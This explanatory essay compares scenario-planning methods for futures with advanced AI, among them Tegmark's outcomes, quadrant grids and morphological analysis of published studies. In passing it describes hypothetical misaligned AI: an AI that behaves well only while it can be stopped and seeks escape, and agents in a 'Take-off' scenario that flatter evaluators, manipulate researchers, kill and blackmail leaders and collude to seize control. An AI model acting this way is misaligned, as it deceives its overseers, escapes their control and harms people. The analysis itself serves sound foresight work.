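The sample is large, but the respondents chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public wants. Another problem is that each of the twelve outcomes combines several features. Someone who votes for the libertarian utopia may like property rights, or may hope to become an upload and live forever, and the vote does not distinguish these reasons.

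Even the outcomes with cheerful names have serious drawbacks. Property rights are the only rule in the libertarian utopia, so nothing prevents poverty, violence or servitude among its humans. Tegmark adds that a vindictive person could legally upload a copy of an enemy and torture it in a virtual world, causing more intense and longer-lasting pain than a biological body could bear.

Van Belle, whose tentative moral principles for a sentient superintelligence appeared in the previous section, rates some of Tegmark's outcomes from the human point of view:

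| Outcome | Humanity's position | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian or egalitarian utopia | Lives in peace with AI, with or without private property | Very good |
| Protector god | Lives in something like heaven, perhaps without noticing the AI's help | Very good |
| Benevolent dictator | Obeys an AI that governs for its benefit | Good |
| Descendants | Receives care from AI, as parents do from a child | Good |
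| Enslaved god | Lives with an AI that carries out the wishes of a human elite | Good or bad |
| Zookeeper | Survives in part, with some care | Very bad |
| Conquerors | Dies out | Horrible |

Van Belle leaves out Tegmark's gatekeeper, 1984, reversion and self-destruction outcomes, and changes some of the others. Tegmark's descendants replace humanity, like children whose parents do not live to see everything they achieve, while Van Belle's look after parents who are still alive. Van Belle's rating of "good" therefore applies to a gentler scenario and does not carry over to the one in *Life 3.0*, which ends in human extinction. He also includes a superintelligence in the egalitarian utopia, although Tegmark's definition does not.

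He rates the protector god above the benevolent dictator. Both have complete power and use it for people's benefit, so he may be giving credit for the feeling of freedom. Someone who minds being deceived might reverse the order.

The ratings come at the end of an appendix on what a sentient superintelligence might do to people. Van Belle thinks it would have little reason to enslave them, because robots do physical work more cheaply and reliably and a superintelligence would not need to force humans to think for it. He finds it easier to imagine a superintelligence limiting people's freedom, perhaps to prevent wars or pollution, and observes that any government limits freedom. But people can usually replace a human government, at least in the long run, while a superintelligent dictator would be harder to remove than any government has ever been.

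### Gaps, overlaps and outcomes that would not last

Tegmark says that his list is not exhaustive. A longer list, *60+ Possible Futures*, includes worlds in which human-level AI is too difficult for people to invent, needs too much energy or is impossible for some unknown reason. People in these worlds avoid superintelligence without a surveillance state or a return to farming. A column on the website Science 2.0 adds a future in which the machines leave for an orbit around the sun where energy and raw materials are plentiful.

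The four-variable example from the previous section shows another gap in the twelve outcomes, none of which has many superintelligent AIs that people can still stop. The enslaved god is a single AI, and the many AIs of the libertarian utopia are too powerful for anyone to challenge. Yet several companies or countries could each build a superintelligence and keep it under control, at least for a while. The owners might then use their AIs against each other.

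The items also overlap. One of the benevolent dictator's universal rules is that nobody may build a rival superintelligence, and enforcing that rule is the gatekeeper's only function. The dictator's traditional sector, where people grow their own food, resembles reversion but has good medicine, and its libertarian sector has no local rules. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* goes further and treats a world with several centres of power as several endgames at once if people's quality of life depends heavily on where they live. Overlap does little harm when people use a list to start a discussion, but it matters if someone tries to divide probabilities among the twelve, because one world could count under two or three headings.

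Stability is a bigger problem, because Tegmark's chapter covers the next 10,000 years and he doubts that the libertarian utopia would last that long. The AIs might merge, or the most intelligent might take over. They would also need a reason to keep respecting the property of humans they don't need. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggests that AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that human genes created human minds, yet people use birth control instead of spreading those genes. Even if AIs followed the rules on property, they could persuade people to sell their land, perhaps to save a sick child. Humanity could then die out within a few thousand years as birth rates fell.

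The enslaved god has a similar weakness. Suppose its jailers are so careful that it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping each year. The chance that it is still confined after a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After ten thousand years, it is about one in 22,000. The same arithmetic applies to 1984 and reversion, which last only as long as every generation keeps up the ban.

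Extinction is permanent, and rule by a superintelligence might be nearly so. *Ranking the endgames* argues that most plausible superintelligences would have stable values and would keep steering the world toward them. If that is right, several of Tegmark's outcomes would turn into others. The enslaved god would escape and become a conqueror or a dictator, depending on what it wants, and the libertarian utopia would end when one AI defeated the rest. A list of end states does not show these transitions, so anyone who uses it for planning has to add an account of how each outcome begins and what keeps it going.

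### Choosing two axes

A four-quadrant grid makes the choice of variables explicit. Its author picks two uncertain questions, gives each two possible answers, and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. Koebe, Schillings and Schwarz, in a 2023 article for the *Journal of Futures Studies*, call the approach "intuitive logic" and trace its first description to a 1992 article by Paul Schoemaker and Kees van der Heijden about planning at Shell. The usual procedure has four steps:

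1. List the driving forces, meaning developments that could push the future in one direction or another.
2. Rank each force by how much it would affect the question and by how uncertain it is.
3. Choose two forces that rank high on both counts, and define the two ends of each.
4. Cross them to make four quadrants, and write a story for each that explains how the world got there.

Suppose a government team wants to know how a superintelligent AI might treat its citizens. It lists falling computing costs, the colour of the robots, whether people can stop the AI, how the AI weighs human interests, and how many AIs there are. The colour of the robots has little effect, so the team drops it. It expects computing to get cheaper whatever happens, so cheap computing goes into all four stories as what Wack called a predetermined element. The other three forces are both important and uncertain. A grid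 has room for two, and the team chooses power and disposition:

| | The AI values human interests | The AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans can stop it** | People correct its mistakes, and it helps them to do so | It behaves well while people can punish it, and looks for a way out |
| **Humans cannot stop it** | It looks after people on its own terms | People keep only what it has no use for |

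Each story now differs from every other in at least one way the team considers important. Using the grid, the team also found a scenario that Tegmark's names don't suggest, in which an AI that cares nothing for people behaves well only because they can still switch it off.

An essay written in November 2023 for Imagining the Digital Future uses quite different axes. One is whether people can see and refuse the role AI plays in their lives, and the other is whether an AI can refuse an illegal or unethical order. If both can refuse, the result is "Careful Choices", which the essay describes as the healthiest world. If only people can refuse, AI becomes infrastructure, about as influential as corporations are now. If only the AI can refuse, it acts as a conscience for rulers whom nobody else can check. If neither can refuse, the result is "And Then It Got Worse", which the essay describes as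 depressingly close to the 2020s.

This grid applies even to AI that is not superintelligent, because a fairly simple system could recognise an illegal order. It also shows that obedience is not the same as safety, since an AI that people can always command, as in the enslaved god scenario, is only as good as whoever commands it.

### A grid for superintelligence and health

Koebe and colleagues apply the method to population health. They started from an earlier analysis by Reinhart and Greiner (2019), who had considered whether a superintelligence dominates humans and whether its disposition toward them is positive or negative. They kept dominance as one axis and made the effect on population health the other:

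| | Good for health | Bad for health |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence dominates** | The monitored and controlled universe (China's social credit system) | The profit-maximising universe (Facebook) |
| **Humans dominate** | The self-optimised universe (Silicon Valley's hopes for a technological singularity) | The manipulative universe (disinformation about Covid-19 vaccines) |

The case in brackets is a present-day analogy that they use to make each scenario concrete.

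In the monitored universe, a superintelligence tracks everyone's behaviour and nudges them toward healthy habits. People live longer and public spending on health falls. The poor gain most, because unhealthy habits harm them most. But people lose much of their privacy and freedom to choose, and an authoritarian government might use the system for its own purposes. Koebe and colleagues conclude that such a system would need public acceptance, safeguards in the algorithm and a division of power over it. They suggest that policymakers could introduce it through surveillance built to counter outside threats such as terrorism, which seems a poor way to earn public acceptance.

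In the self-optimised universe, people use superintelligence as a tool and decide for themselves. They need to know a lot about health to use it well, and the rich may get the best treatments first. Koebe and colleagues therefore recommend health education, equal access and a supervisory authority to keep any company from dominating the market.

In the profit-maximising universe, companies use superintelligence to make as much money as possible and accept the harm to health as collateral damage. The scenario is compared to Facebook, whose leaked documents revealed practices that put profit ahead of public health. Regulators cannot keep up because they know far less about the systems than the companies do. In the manipulative universe, states and other organisations use AI to spread falsehoods for their own advantage. People lose trust in medicine, avoid vaccination and become ill more often.

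The four stories describe real dangers, but the axes separate them less clearly than they seem to. The superintelligence is supposed to dominate humans in the profit-maximising universe, but for most of the story companies use it as a tool, and a handful of firms dominate the public. Humans also use AI against other humans in the manipulative universe. Both scenarios have much the same outcome, with worse health, higher costs, lower productivity and a divided society, so the grid arguably produces three different worlds rather than four.

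This may result from how Koebe and colleagues chose the axes. They state that they adapted the earlier model and looked for characteristics that fitted it, without explicitly identifying the driving forces. They therefore had no ranking to show that these two questions mattered most. A panel of experts checked the scenarios for contradictions, but a scenario without contradictions can still be in the wrong quadrant.

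Replacing disposition with health also made the grid worse at showing how an AI weighs people's interests, though health is a reasonable measure for a health ministry. An AI that exterminated humanity would be bad for population health, so it would fall in the same quadrant as Facebook. Tegmark's zookeeper would count as good for health if it kept its captives fit.

The analogies make this problem worse because they all involve present technology and human institutions. Koebe and colleagues admit this limitation and say that none of the scenarios will occur in pure form. The cases make the stories easier to believe, but they also make a superintelligence seem no more powerful than a social network. Their main proposal is to write laws for algorithms into constitutions, drawing on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put the protection of human life first. Humans could enforce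 such a law on the companies that build AI as long as humans were dominant, but under a dominant superintelligence it would help only if developers had already built it into the system and it worked.

### Where grids fail

A grid works best when its two axes can vary independently. If each end of each axis has a 50 percent chance and the axes are independent, each quadrant has a 25 percent chance. If one axis matches the other nine times out of ten, two opposite quadrants have a 45 percent chance each and the other two only 5 percent each. A grid with the AI's power on one axis and its share of the economy on the other would have this problem, because it is hard to imagine an AI that runs nearly everything but has no power, or a supremely powerful one with no part in the economy. The team would have to write implausible scenarios for those two quadrants or leave them empty.

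The two axes in the Imagining the Digital Future essay may not be independent. The essayist doubts that developers would make AIs refuse orders unless they faced legal pressure, probably after some awful event. A country angry enough to pass such a law would probably also give its citizens more say over AI. If so, "Careful Choices" and "And Then It Got Worse" are the worlds to expect, and the two mixed ones need a special explanation.

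An unlikely quadrant can still be worth writing a scenario for, as Shell's "three-miracles" scenario was. Including it does harm when readers assume the four outcomes are equally likely because their boxes are the same size.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* charts 34 possible futures by how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Most of them lie on the side where humans surrender control. This partly reflects which futures people have invented, since stories about AI taking over are more exciting than stories about AI that stays a tool. The clustering does not prove that the axes are correlated, which would require wellbeing to rise or fall with control. A four-quadrant grid drawn on these axes would have one story per quadrant, however many different futures lay inside it.

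A worse limitation is that two axes cannot represent power, disposition and number at once. The government team's grid reduces the 24 configurations of the four-variable example to four boxes. The two boxes for an AI that values human interests contain four configurations each. The two boxes for an AI that does not value them contain eight each, because they combine indifference and hostility. The box in which people cannot stop such an AI therefore includes both the paperclip AI and one that keeps people alive to hurt them. It also includes both a single AI and many AIs.

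The team could draw a separate grid for each pair of variables. Four variables would produce six grids with 24 quadrants in total, but each quadrant would fix only two of the variables. A grid of power and disposition, for example, would leave out the number of AIs.

Each added axis multiplies the number of worlds. Three questions with two answers each give eight worlds, and four give sixteen. The Science 2.0 column has four driving forces, including better algorithms and the rush to market, and each may speed up, slow down or hold steady. Any direction of one force can occur with any direction of the others, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, possible futures. The column counts twelve, apparently by multiplying four by three. Since 81 stories are too many to write, a team that wants to keep all four forces needs a way to discard most of the combinations before it starts writing.

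## Combining many variables by morphological analysis

Morphological analysis starts with every combination of the variables' values and uses rules to remove the impossible ones, so nobody has to read them all. Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, developed it in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) gives examples from about 80 articles, on subjects from engineering design to creative writing.

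### From combinations to pairs

An analyst who uses the method goes through five steps:

1. Choose the dimensions and list the values each can take.
2. Form all the configurations by taking one value from every dimension.
3. List every pair of values that come from different dimensions, and judge whether both could be true in one scenario.
4. Delete every configuration that contains a rejected pair.
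5. Group or select the survivors, and write a story for each one kept.

Step 3, the cross-consistency assessment, makes the method practical because a large field has far fewer pairs of values than configurations. If the dimensions have v₁, v₂, and so on up to v_N values, there are v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N configurations. The number of pairs is the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two dimensions i and j. A quick way to find this sum is to square the total number of values, subtract the square of each dimension's number of values, and halve the result.

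Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, works through a field of five dimensions with 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values, which has 768 configurations and 144 pairs. When every dimension has four values, the numbers grow as follows:

| Dimensions | Pairs to judge | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
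| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

Each new dimension multiplies the number of configurations by four, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of dimensions. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of seven dimensions with six values each, which have 279,936 configurations. At one minute each, a team working around the clock would need more than six months to check every configuration, but less than thirteen hours to check the 756 pairs.

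Large fields also shrink the most, because their configurations contain more pairs and so have more chances to fail. A configuration with four dimensions contains six pairs, and one with fourteen contains 91. If judges rejected one pair in twenty at random, about 74 percent of the four-dimensional configurations would survive on average, but only about 1 percent of the fourteen-dimensional ones. Ritchey says a typical field shrinks by 90 or even 99 percent.

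### Reasons for rejecting a pair

Some pairs of values contradict each other by definition. In the 1990s, a Swedish team studied the future of the country's bomb shelters. One dimension was where to build them, with values including "only largest cities". Another was the aim of the policy, with values including giving everybody in Sweden the same quality of shelter. No programme could do both. Ritchey defends keeping such dimensions, although some modellers see the overlap as bad practice. One of the Swedish dimensions came from a study of costs and engineering and the other from a government programme, so the contradiction revealed a conflict that planners needed to know about.

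More often, a pair conflicts with what people know about the world. A Japanese study of disasters crossed types of hazard with ways to reduce the risk, and rejected the pairing of earthquakes with prevention. Builders can make an earthquake less deadly, but nobody can yet stop one from happening. Such judgements can go out of date, and those about superintelligence rest on much less evidence than those about earthquakes.

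Finally, a team may reject a pair because it would be bad practice or morally wrong. Ritchey says analysts must use these normative constraints with care and label them clearly. Otherwise a reader may conclude that something cannot happen when the team only thinks it should not happen.

For each pair of values, the judges ask only whether the two can exist together, not whether one causes the other. This simple question quickly exposes vague definitions. For example, a judge deciding whether "many AIs" can go with "values human interests" will soon ask whether all of the AIs value human interests or only most of them.

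### Thirty pairs

In the four-variable example, disposition has three values and the other variables have two each, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 24, configurations. Disposition forms six pairs of values with each of the other three variables, for 18 pairs. Any two of those three variables form four pairs, which adds 12 more for a total of 30. With so few variables, there are more pairs than configurations, and a team could read all 24 configurations instead, but working through the pairs is still useful as an illustration.

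None of the 30 pairs contradicts itself, so rejecting any of them depends on a claim about how AI is likely to turn out. Two look doubtful enough to reject.

The first pair is hostility and merely functional self-awareness. A sentient AI might turn hostile because of a grudge, but an unfeeling one would have to get the goal from its developers or by accident, and few developers would want an AI that was hostile to everyone. The pair occurs in four configurations because power and number can each take two values.

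The other rejected pair is hostility with many AIs. Since "many" means AIs with separate goals, it would be a strange coincidence if they all wanted people to suffer. This pair also occurs in four configurations, but two of those four also contain the first pair, so rejecting both pairs removes six configurations (4 + 4 − 2) and leaves 18. Only two of the 18 involve hostility. Both have a single sentient AI, which people can stop in one configuration but not in the other.

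Either rejection could be wrong. An army might train an unfeeling AI to hurt an enemy population, and the goal might spread to everyone else. Twenty companies that train their AIs in the same way might all make the same mistake. Unlike a list such as Tegmark's, morphological analysis lets a reader who wants to restore the unfeeling hostile AI drop that rejection and recount, which leaves 20 configurations.

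A hostile AI that humans can stop remains a possible combination. Humans might not stop it at once, because it would have good reason to hide its hostility.

A team can also reject pairs it should keep. Ritchey warns against treating two dimensions as directly connected when they are connected only through a third. In the example, hostile AIs now have to be both sentient and alone. Somebody might infer that all sentient AIs have to be alone and reject the pairing of sentience with many AIs. This would remove another four configurations, none of which has hostile AIs. In one of them, people control many friendly, sentient AIs and have to decide whether companies may delete them.

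Rejecting configurations on normative grounds could remove the same world. Suppose a ministry believes that nobody should have the power to shut down a sentient being, so it rejects every configuration in which people can stop a sentient AI. This would remove five of the 18 configurations, including those in which the abuse that worries the ministry could occur.

Once a team has made the rejections, it can fix one value and see what follows. If it chooses "many AIs", the AIs must value human interests or be indifferent to them. If it chooses "hostile", there must be one AI and it must be sentient. In this small field, these results only repeat the two rejections, but with fourteen dimensions, rejections can combine to rule out a value that no single rejection rules out.

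### A language model as an assistant

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) followed these steps closely in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, a study of Earth a thousand years from now. The technosphere is, roughly, everything a civilisation has built. The researchers wanted to help astronomers who search other planets for signs of technology and have only one inhabited planet to learn from.

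They split the problem into two fields. The smaller one, with 16 configurations and 20 pairs of values, described society by whether resources are scarce, who rules (one, few, all or none), and whether society is hierarchical or distributed. The larger one, with 360 configurations and 113 pairs, described technology by five dimensions, such as how far it overlaps with the living world and how much it operates without humans.

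Claude, Anthropic's language model, first assessed the pairs, giving short arguments for and against the consistency of each. The researchers then checked and corrected its work and gave each pair a score from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They report that Claude saved them a lot of time but made some mistakes. A team studying how AI might treat people would have another reason to have humans make the final decisions, because the model would be judging the likely behaviour of systems like itself.

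| Field | Pairs rejected | Configurations left |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 8 of 20 | 3 of 16 |
| Technology | 50 of 113 | 11 of 360 |

In both fields, the researchers rejected fewer than half of the pairs, but this eliminated more than 80 percent of the configurations. No world without rulers remained. The results also depend on the cutoff score. For society they kept pairs that scored 2 or 3, but for technology they kept only those that scored 3. They note that the technology field was fairly large and that any reduction would make the later analysis easier. This is an understandable reason for a stricter standard, but it is unrelated to whether the rejected worlds could exist.

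The two fields together had 5,760 combinations (16 × 360), and the half-scenarios that survived in each field still made 33 (3 × 11). To narrow these down, Haqq-Misra and colleagues gave each half-scenario a myth, such as "philosopher-king" for rule by one person, and asked whether the myths were compatible. Sixteen combinations passed, and grouping similar technologies left ten scenarios. This test is much looser than judging pairs of defined values. For example, rule by one person survived only in a world with technology like today's, although it is easy to imagine an autocrat who re-engineers a planet.

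In one of the ten scenarios, "Deus Ex Machina", AI becomes sentient, leaves Earth and builds huge structures across the solar system. It leaves behind a few technological gifts that free humans from scarcity. The AI is unusually generous, but neither field had a dimension for sentience or for how AI treats people. The fields specified highly autonomous technology spread through space, and a human society with plentiful resources and power shared by everybody. The people on Earth have almost no technology of their own, so the AI's generosity may be mainly a plot device to explain their wealth. All ten scenarios assume that humans survive, so the set could not include a thousand-year future in which AI kills everyone.

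### Fifteen million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), later published in the journal *Futures*, was an early large application of morphological analysis to advanced AI. It uses fourteen dimensions in three groups. Six describe the technology, including how capable it becomes, how fast it takes off and how widely it spreads. Three cover competition and danger, and five cover control, such as who builds the AI, in which region and under what rules.

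Four of the dimensions have four values and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, configurations. The paper says there are 47 values in total, but its table lists 46, which is also the total implied by the multiplication.

Morphological studies usually bring a small group of experts together to judge the pairs. Kilian and colleagues thought that knowledge of this subject was too scattered for that, so they sent out a survey. They approached AI companies, universities, machine-learning researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums on AI safety. Respondents rated each value separately for how likely it was and how much it would affect society and security. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. Some of the average ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

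| Value | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, within minutes to days | 88 | 45 |
| AI arms race between countries | 86 | 67 |
| AI that seeks power or influence | 84 | 65 |
| High-level AI in under 20 years | 78 | 42 |
| Failures of AI systems as the main danger | 68 | 74 |
| Advanced AI at leading companies in several countries | 56 | 66 |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 33 |
| International cooperation on AI | 13 | 37 |

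Respondents seem to have understood "impact" as harm or disruption, since worldwide cooperation would surely have a large effect. They gave fast takeoff the highest impact of all 46 values but considered a more moderate takeoff likelier, at 55. Kilian and colleagues took this as a sign that researchers were moving away from the older idea that one laboratory would suddenly produce a superintelligence.

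Survey participants rated the likelihood of each value separately, so the ratings are not probabilities in the ordinary sense. For example, high-level AI in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in more than 40 years received 42, 66 and 43. These add up to 151, even though the three values are alternatives, apart from some careless overlap in their definitions.

The next step departs further from the method, because the researchers averaged two values' likelihood ratings instead of checking whether the values could exist together. For example, a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself into a superintelligence within days, contradicts low capability, in which AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022. Their likelihoods are 45 and 27, so the pair still gets a 36. Even if the two values were compatible, the chance of both could never be higher than the chance of the less likely one.

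Kilian and colleagues say they removed inconsistent pairs, but the example they give is a value paired with itself. They report 1,120 pairs, while 46 values in fourteen dimensions allow only 981. Their appendix also describes three ways superintelligence might emerge, some of which appear in the results. Adding these three as a fifteenth dimension would give 1,119 pairs, one fewer than they report. If this is what they did, they can hardly have rejected any pairs for inconsistency.

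A real check would have found that the definition of misuse as the main danger, taken literally, is incompatible with all three values of another dimension, technical safety risk. The definition begins "Alignment is under control", meaning that AI systems have the goals their developers intended, but each of the three values describes a serious problem with the AI's goals. Rejecting those three pairs would delete a third of the field, or just over five million configurations. Misuse is nevertheless the main danger in one of the four final scenarios.

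### What the correlations measure

Kilian and colleagues also calculated how closely the ratings for different dimensions moved together. Some of the correlations are very high, such as 0.993 between race dynamics (how companies and countries compete) and the kind of developer, where 1 is a perfect match. They suggest that such relationships could help analysts choose warning signs, and that a change in one factor could influence another.

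Respondents' scoring habits could produce much of this. The correlations were presumably calculated across respondents. Suppose that some people score everything high and others score everything low, and that this tendency varies as much as their opinions on individual questions. Two answers would then have a correlation of 0.5 even if nobody believed that the subjects were related. Kilian and colleagues averaged the three or four values in each dimension before they correlated the dimensions, which would raise the correlation further. An average of three answers keeps all of the variation in personal tendency but only a third of the question-by-question variation, so the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. With four answers it is 0.8.

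They did find that scoring habits differed. People with only basic knowledge of AI safety used extreme scores much more than experts did.

General pessimism might explain the negative correlations, such as −0.76 between risk and governance, though generous scoring cannot. A worried respondent could rate every danger as likely and every safeguard as unlikely without having any view on how one affects the other. The researchers linked each pair of values that correlated strongly, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into two communities, which look very much like the opinions of pessimists and optimists. The first contains fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance and AI that seeks influence. The second contains cooperation, strong governance and a wait of more than 40 years.

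The pessimists may have reasons that link the items. Someone might expect an arms race because they expect powerful AI soon, and the correlation would then reflect a belief about cause and effect rather than a gloomy temperament. Respondents were told to judge every value independently, so their answers can't show which explanation is right. That would have required conditional questions, such as how likely an arms race would be if takeoff were fast.

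### Four futures from similar scores

The researchers used the k-means algorithm to turn the pairs into scenarios. It places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers set the number of groups to four and matched each value to the group where it scored highest. The algorithm groups pairs with similar ratings, whether or not the events could happen in the same world.

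The four futures are still easy to tell apart. In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward, AI stays weak for decades, and the main danger is its misuse in cyberattacks. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies become more powerful than states, and AI develops faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", there is no single powerful AI, but large numbers of simpler agents organise themselves across computer networks and become hard to control. In "Emergence", a country outside the West wins an arms race when a fast takeoff produces an AI that seeks power. Based on respondents' ratings, this last future was the least likely of the four and the most damaging.

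The clustering produced a few combinations that a writer might not have thought of. In "Accelerating Change", for example, robots and simulated bodies drive AI progress, and safety standards improve despite fierce competition. These combinations may be discoveries or may have arisen by accident from similar scores. Judging each pair would have helped to tell which.

For the question of how AI treats people, the values chosen for each dimension matter more than the statistics. Only the technical safety dimension deals directly with an AI's goals, and it covers three ways they can go wrong. None of the fifteen million configurations includes an AI that cares about people or mentions whether an AI can feel.

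### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took nearly the opposite approach with a small field and a lot of discussion. Its staff began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although the published tables list only 22. They then kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another and gave each a yes-or-no definition:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks.
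- AI can make AI research at least three times faster.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers have a method, called scalable alignment, that makes even AI beyond human understanding share their goals.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
- Anyone can download a very powerful model.
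- The US and China are in an escalating race for strategic advantage.
- A binding international agreement limits dangerous AI development.

Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, configurations. The Centre published four rules for excluding some of them:

| Excluded combination | Reason | Configurations removed by this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| No scalable alignment, no fast AI research | Misalignment matters less if AI stays weak | 128 |
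| A developer a year ahead, a narrow US lead over China, no agreement | The conditions conflict | 64 |
| A powerful downloadable model, no large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy | 128 |
| A US–China race, no fast AI research | Governments would not race over weaker AI | 128 |

The rules overlap, so the numbers in the last column do not simply add up. Scalable alignment, fast AI research and the race appear together in two rules, which leave five of their eight combinations. The rule on misuse leaves three of four combinations, and the rule on national leads leaves seven of eight. No rule mentions office agents, so both answers remain. The product is 5 × 3 × 7 × 2, or 210. (The Centre's printed code for the misuse rule contradicts its explanation, but the total is the same either way.)

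The four rules therefore cut the number of scenarios by a factor of about 2.4, to 210. The Centre's staff then reduced these to about ten typical scenarios, a further factor of 21, by discussing which were similar and which were "must-have" scenarios for policymakers. They acknowledge this and describe their approach as pragmatic, not as a method for others to copy. Another team could apply the same four rules and arrive at a very different final set.

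Only the rule on national leads comes close to a contradiction. If the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, no American company can be a year ahead of everybody. But a Chinese company could be, and it would arguably fit both definitions as written. This rule also involves three values, so a team that checked only pairs would have missed it.

The rule on downloadable models excludes configurations for reasons other than inconsistency. The Centre says that such models could plausibly exist without large-scale misuse, but it left out this possibility because it considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. Without this rule, 280 configurations would remain. However, a future in which downloadable models do little harm is highly relevant to a government deciding whether to restrict them. The final set does include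 one scenario in which free models spread widely and no disaster follows, but most of those models are older or smaller.

The Centre also set aside perceived AI consciousness, which it defined as at least half of Americans believing that AI systems are conscious. It classed this as "upstream", meaning that it matters through its effect on another factor, here the likelihood and details of an international agreement. That may be reasonable in a study for policymakers, but people who thought an AI was conscious might also give it rights or refuse to switch it off, and neither needs a treaty. The published factors did not include whether AI can actually feel.

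### From ten narratives to five scenarios

Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. The Centre excluded people who worked in the AI industry and sought experts in fields such as Chinese policy and biological weapons. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was possible, so the scenario now has both endings.

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, present the result, to which the Centre chose not to attach probabilities. There are five scenarios with two endings each:

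| Scenario | Main development | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Progress slows as good training data runs out | AI becomes a useful everyday tool, or criminals misuse open models |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | Digital workers drive growth, or companies become too strong for governments |
| Diplomacy | A major incident slows development | Cautious progress continues, or competition resumes |
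| Arms Race | The US and China back national projects | War follows an invasion of Taiwan, or three rival blocs watch each other |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | AI looks after people, or it seizes control |

The paper starts with nine dimensions but introduces its five scenarios on a chart with only two, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. Readers may find this easier, but the chart leaves out alignment, which separates the two endings of the Take-off scenario.

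### Two endings of one takeoff

In the first years of Take-off, companies use AI agents to speed up their own research. The agents learn that flattering results earn better ratings and start to describe failures as promising. By September 2027 a small team at the leading company is uneasy because its systems almost never contradict the company's specifications, although older models often did. The team suspects that the systems have learned to predict what evaluators want, but managers ignore the warning. The next system persuades sceptical researchers with arguments designed for each of them. A mathematician, for example, gets a proof built on a favourite technique. By 2030 AI runs entire organisations, and the humans in charge mostly approve its recommendations.

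In the ending called "Loss of Control", the AIs wait until early 2032, when drones the size of birds kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. The AIs blackmail some of the survivors by threatening their families, and the new leaders all demand more robot factories. Most of the AIs never shared their developers' goals, and they don't share one another's either. They avoid fighting because they might destroy each other, and after months of secret bargaining they agree to build a single successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. It takes them six weeks to solve the alignment problem of making sure that Descendent will keep to the bargain.

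Descendent easily crushes human resistance and expands to hundreds of star systems. But a few of its predecessors had some empathy for people, so the compromise includes a network of safe zones with the combined area of North America. People there are healthy, comfortable, and free to do anything but leave. With nothing to strive for, they lose themselves in virtual worlds and have few children. By 2196 there are 220 million of them.

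This AI kills people who are in its way, though not out of hostility, and spares others because a small part of its goals concerns them. Van Belle's argument about resources suggests that even this slight concern would be enough to keep the survivors comfortable, though they would want more than comfort.

The other ending, "The Cognitive Revolution", starts from the same world in 2030, but its AIs mostly act for human welfare. They calm public debate, help run something close to a world government and make everybody richer, while their creators' entertainment businesses distract people from politics. Some AIs develop a passion for mathematics and occasionally take resources that people need. A few countries give AIs formal rights. In the end, humanity slows down to decide what kind of future it wants.

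People in 2030 cannot reliably tell which of the two endings they are heading for, because an AI that shares their goals and one that is waiting to pursue its own both behave well. Özcan and colleagues do not really explain why the AIs turn out well in the happier ending, after companies have neglected safety for years to stay ahead of rivals.

"Loss of Control" also doesn't fit any one of the 24 configurations in the four-variable example, because each configuration allows only one value for power and one for number. The scenario begins with many AIs that people could perhaps still stop and ends with a single AI that nobody can stop.

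## Branching questions and fault trees

A writer can build a tree of scenarios instead of listing every combination and deleting most of them. The first question divides all possible futures into groups, further questions divide each group, and a branch ends when the writer has nothing more to ask about it. For example, the branch in which nobody ever builds a superintelligence can end at once, because it has no AI whose disposition would matter.

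If the answers to each question in a tree cover every remaining case and never overlap, every future reaches exactly one end point. The end points are then exhaustive (no future is left out) and mutually exclusive (no future belongs to two of them), whereas Tegmark's twelve outcomes are neither.

A tree for the four-variable example might start with the question of whether humans can stop the AI. If they can, a ministry worried about cruelty to machines might ask only whether the AI can feel. If they can't, the ministry might ask whether the AI values human interests, is indifferent to them or is hostile to them. The tree's five end points contain 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4 configurations, which together make up all 24.

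It is still a poor tree for many purposes. A hostile AI that is waiting for its chance lands at the same end point as a friendly one, because the ministry never asked about the disposition of an AI that people can stop. Logic can guarantee that a tree is exhaustive, but not that its questions are useful. Asking whether most robots are red would also cover every possible future.

### Seven questions about superintelligence

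A flowchart study of how humans and superintelligence might interact uses seven yes-or-no questions to reach five possible worlds:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is superintelligence technically feasible? | Go to 2 | Go to 7 |
| 2. Can people stop the race to build it? | Go to 7 | Go to 3 |
| 3. Can people keep it under control? | Go to 7 | Go to 4 |
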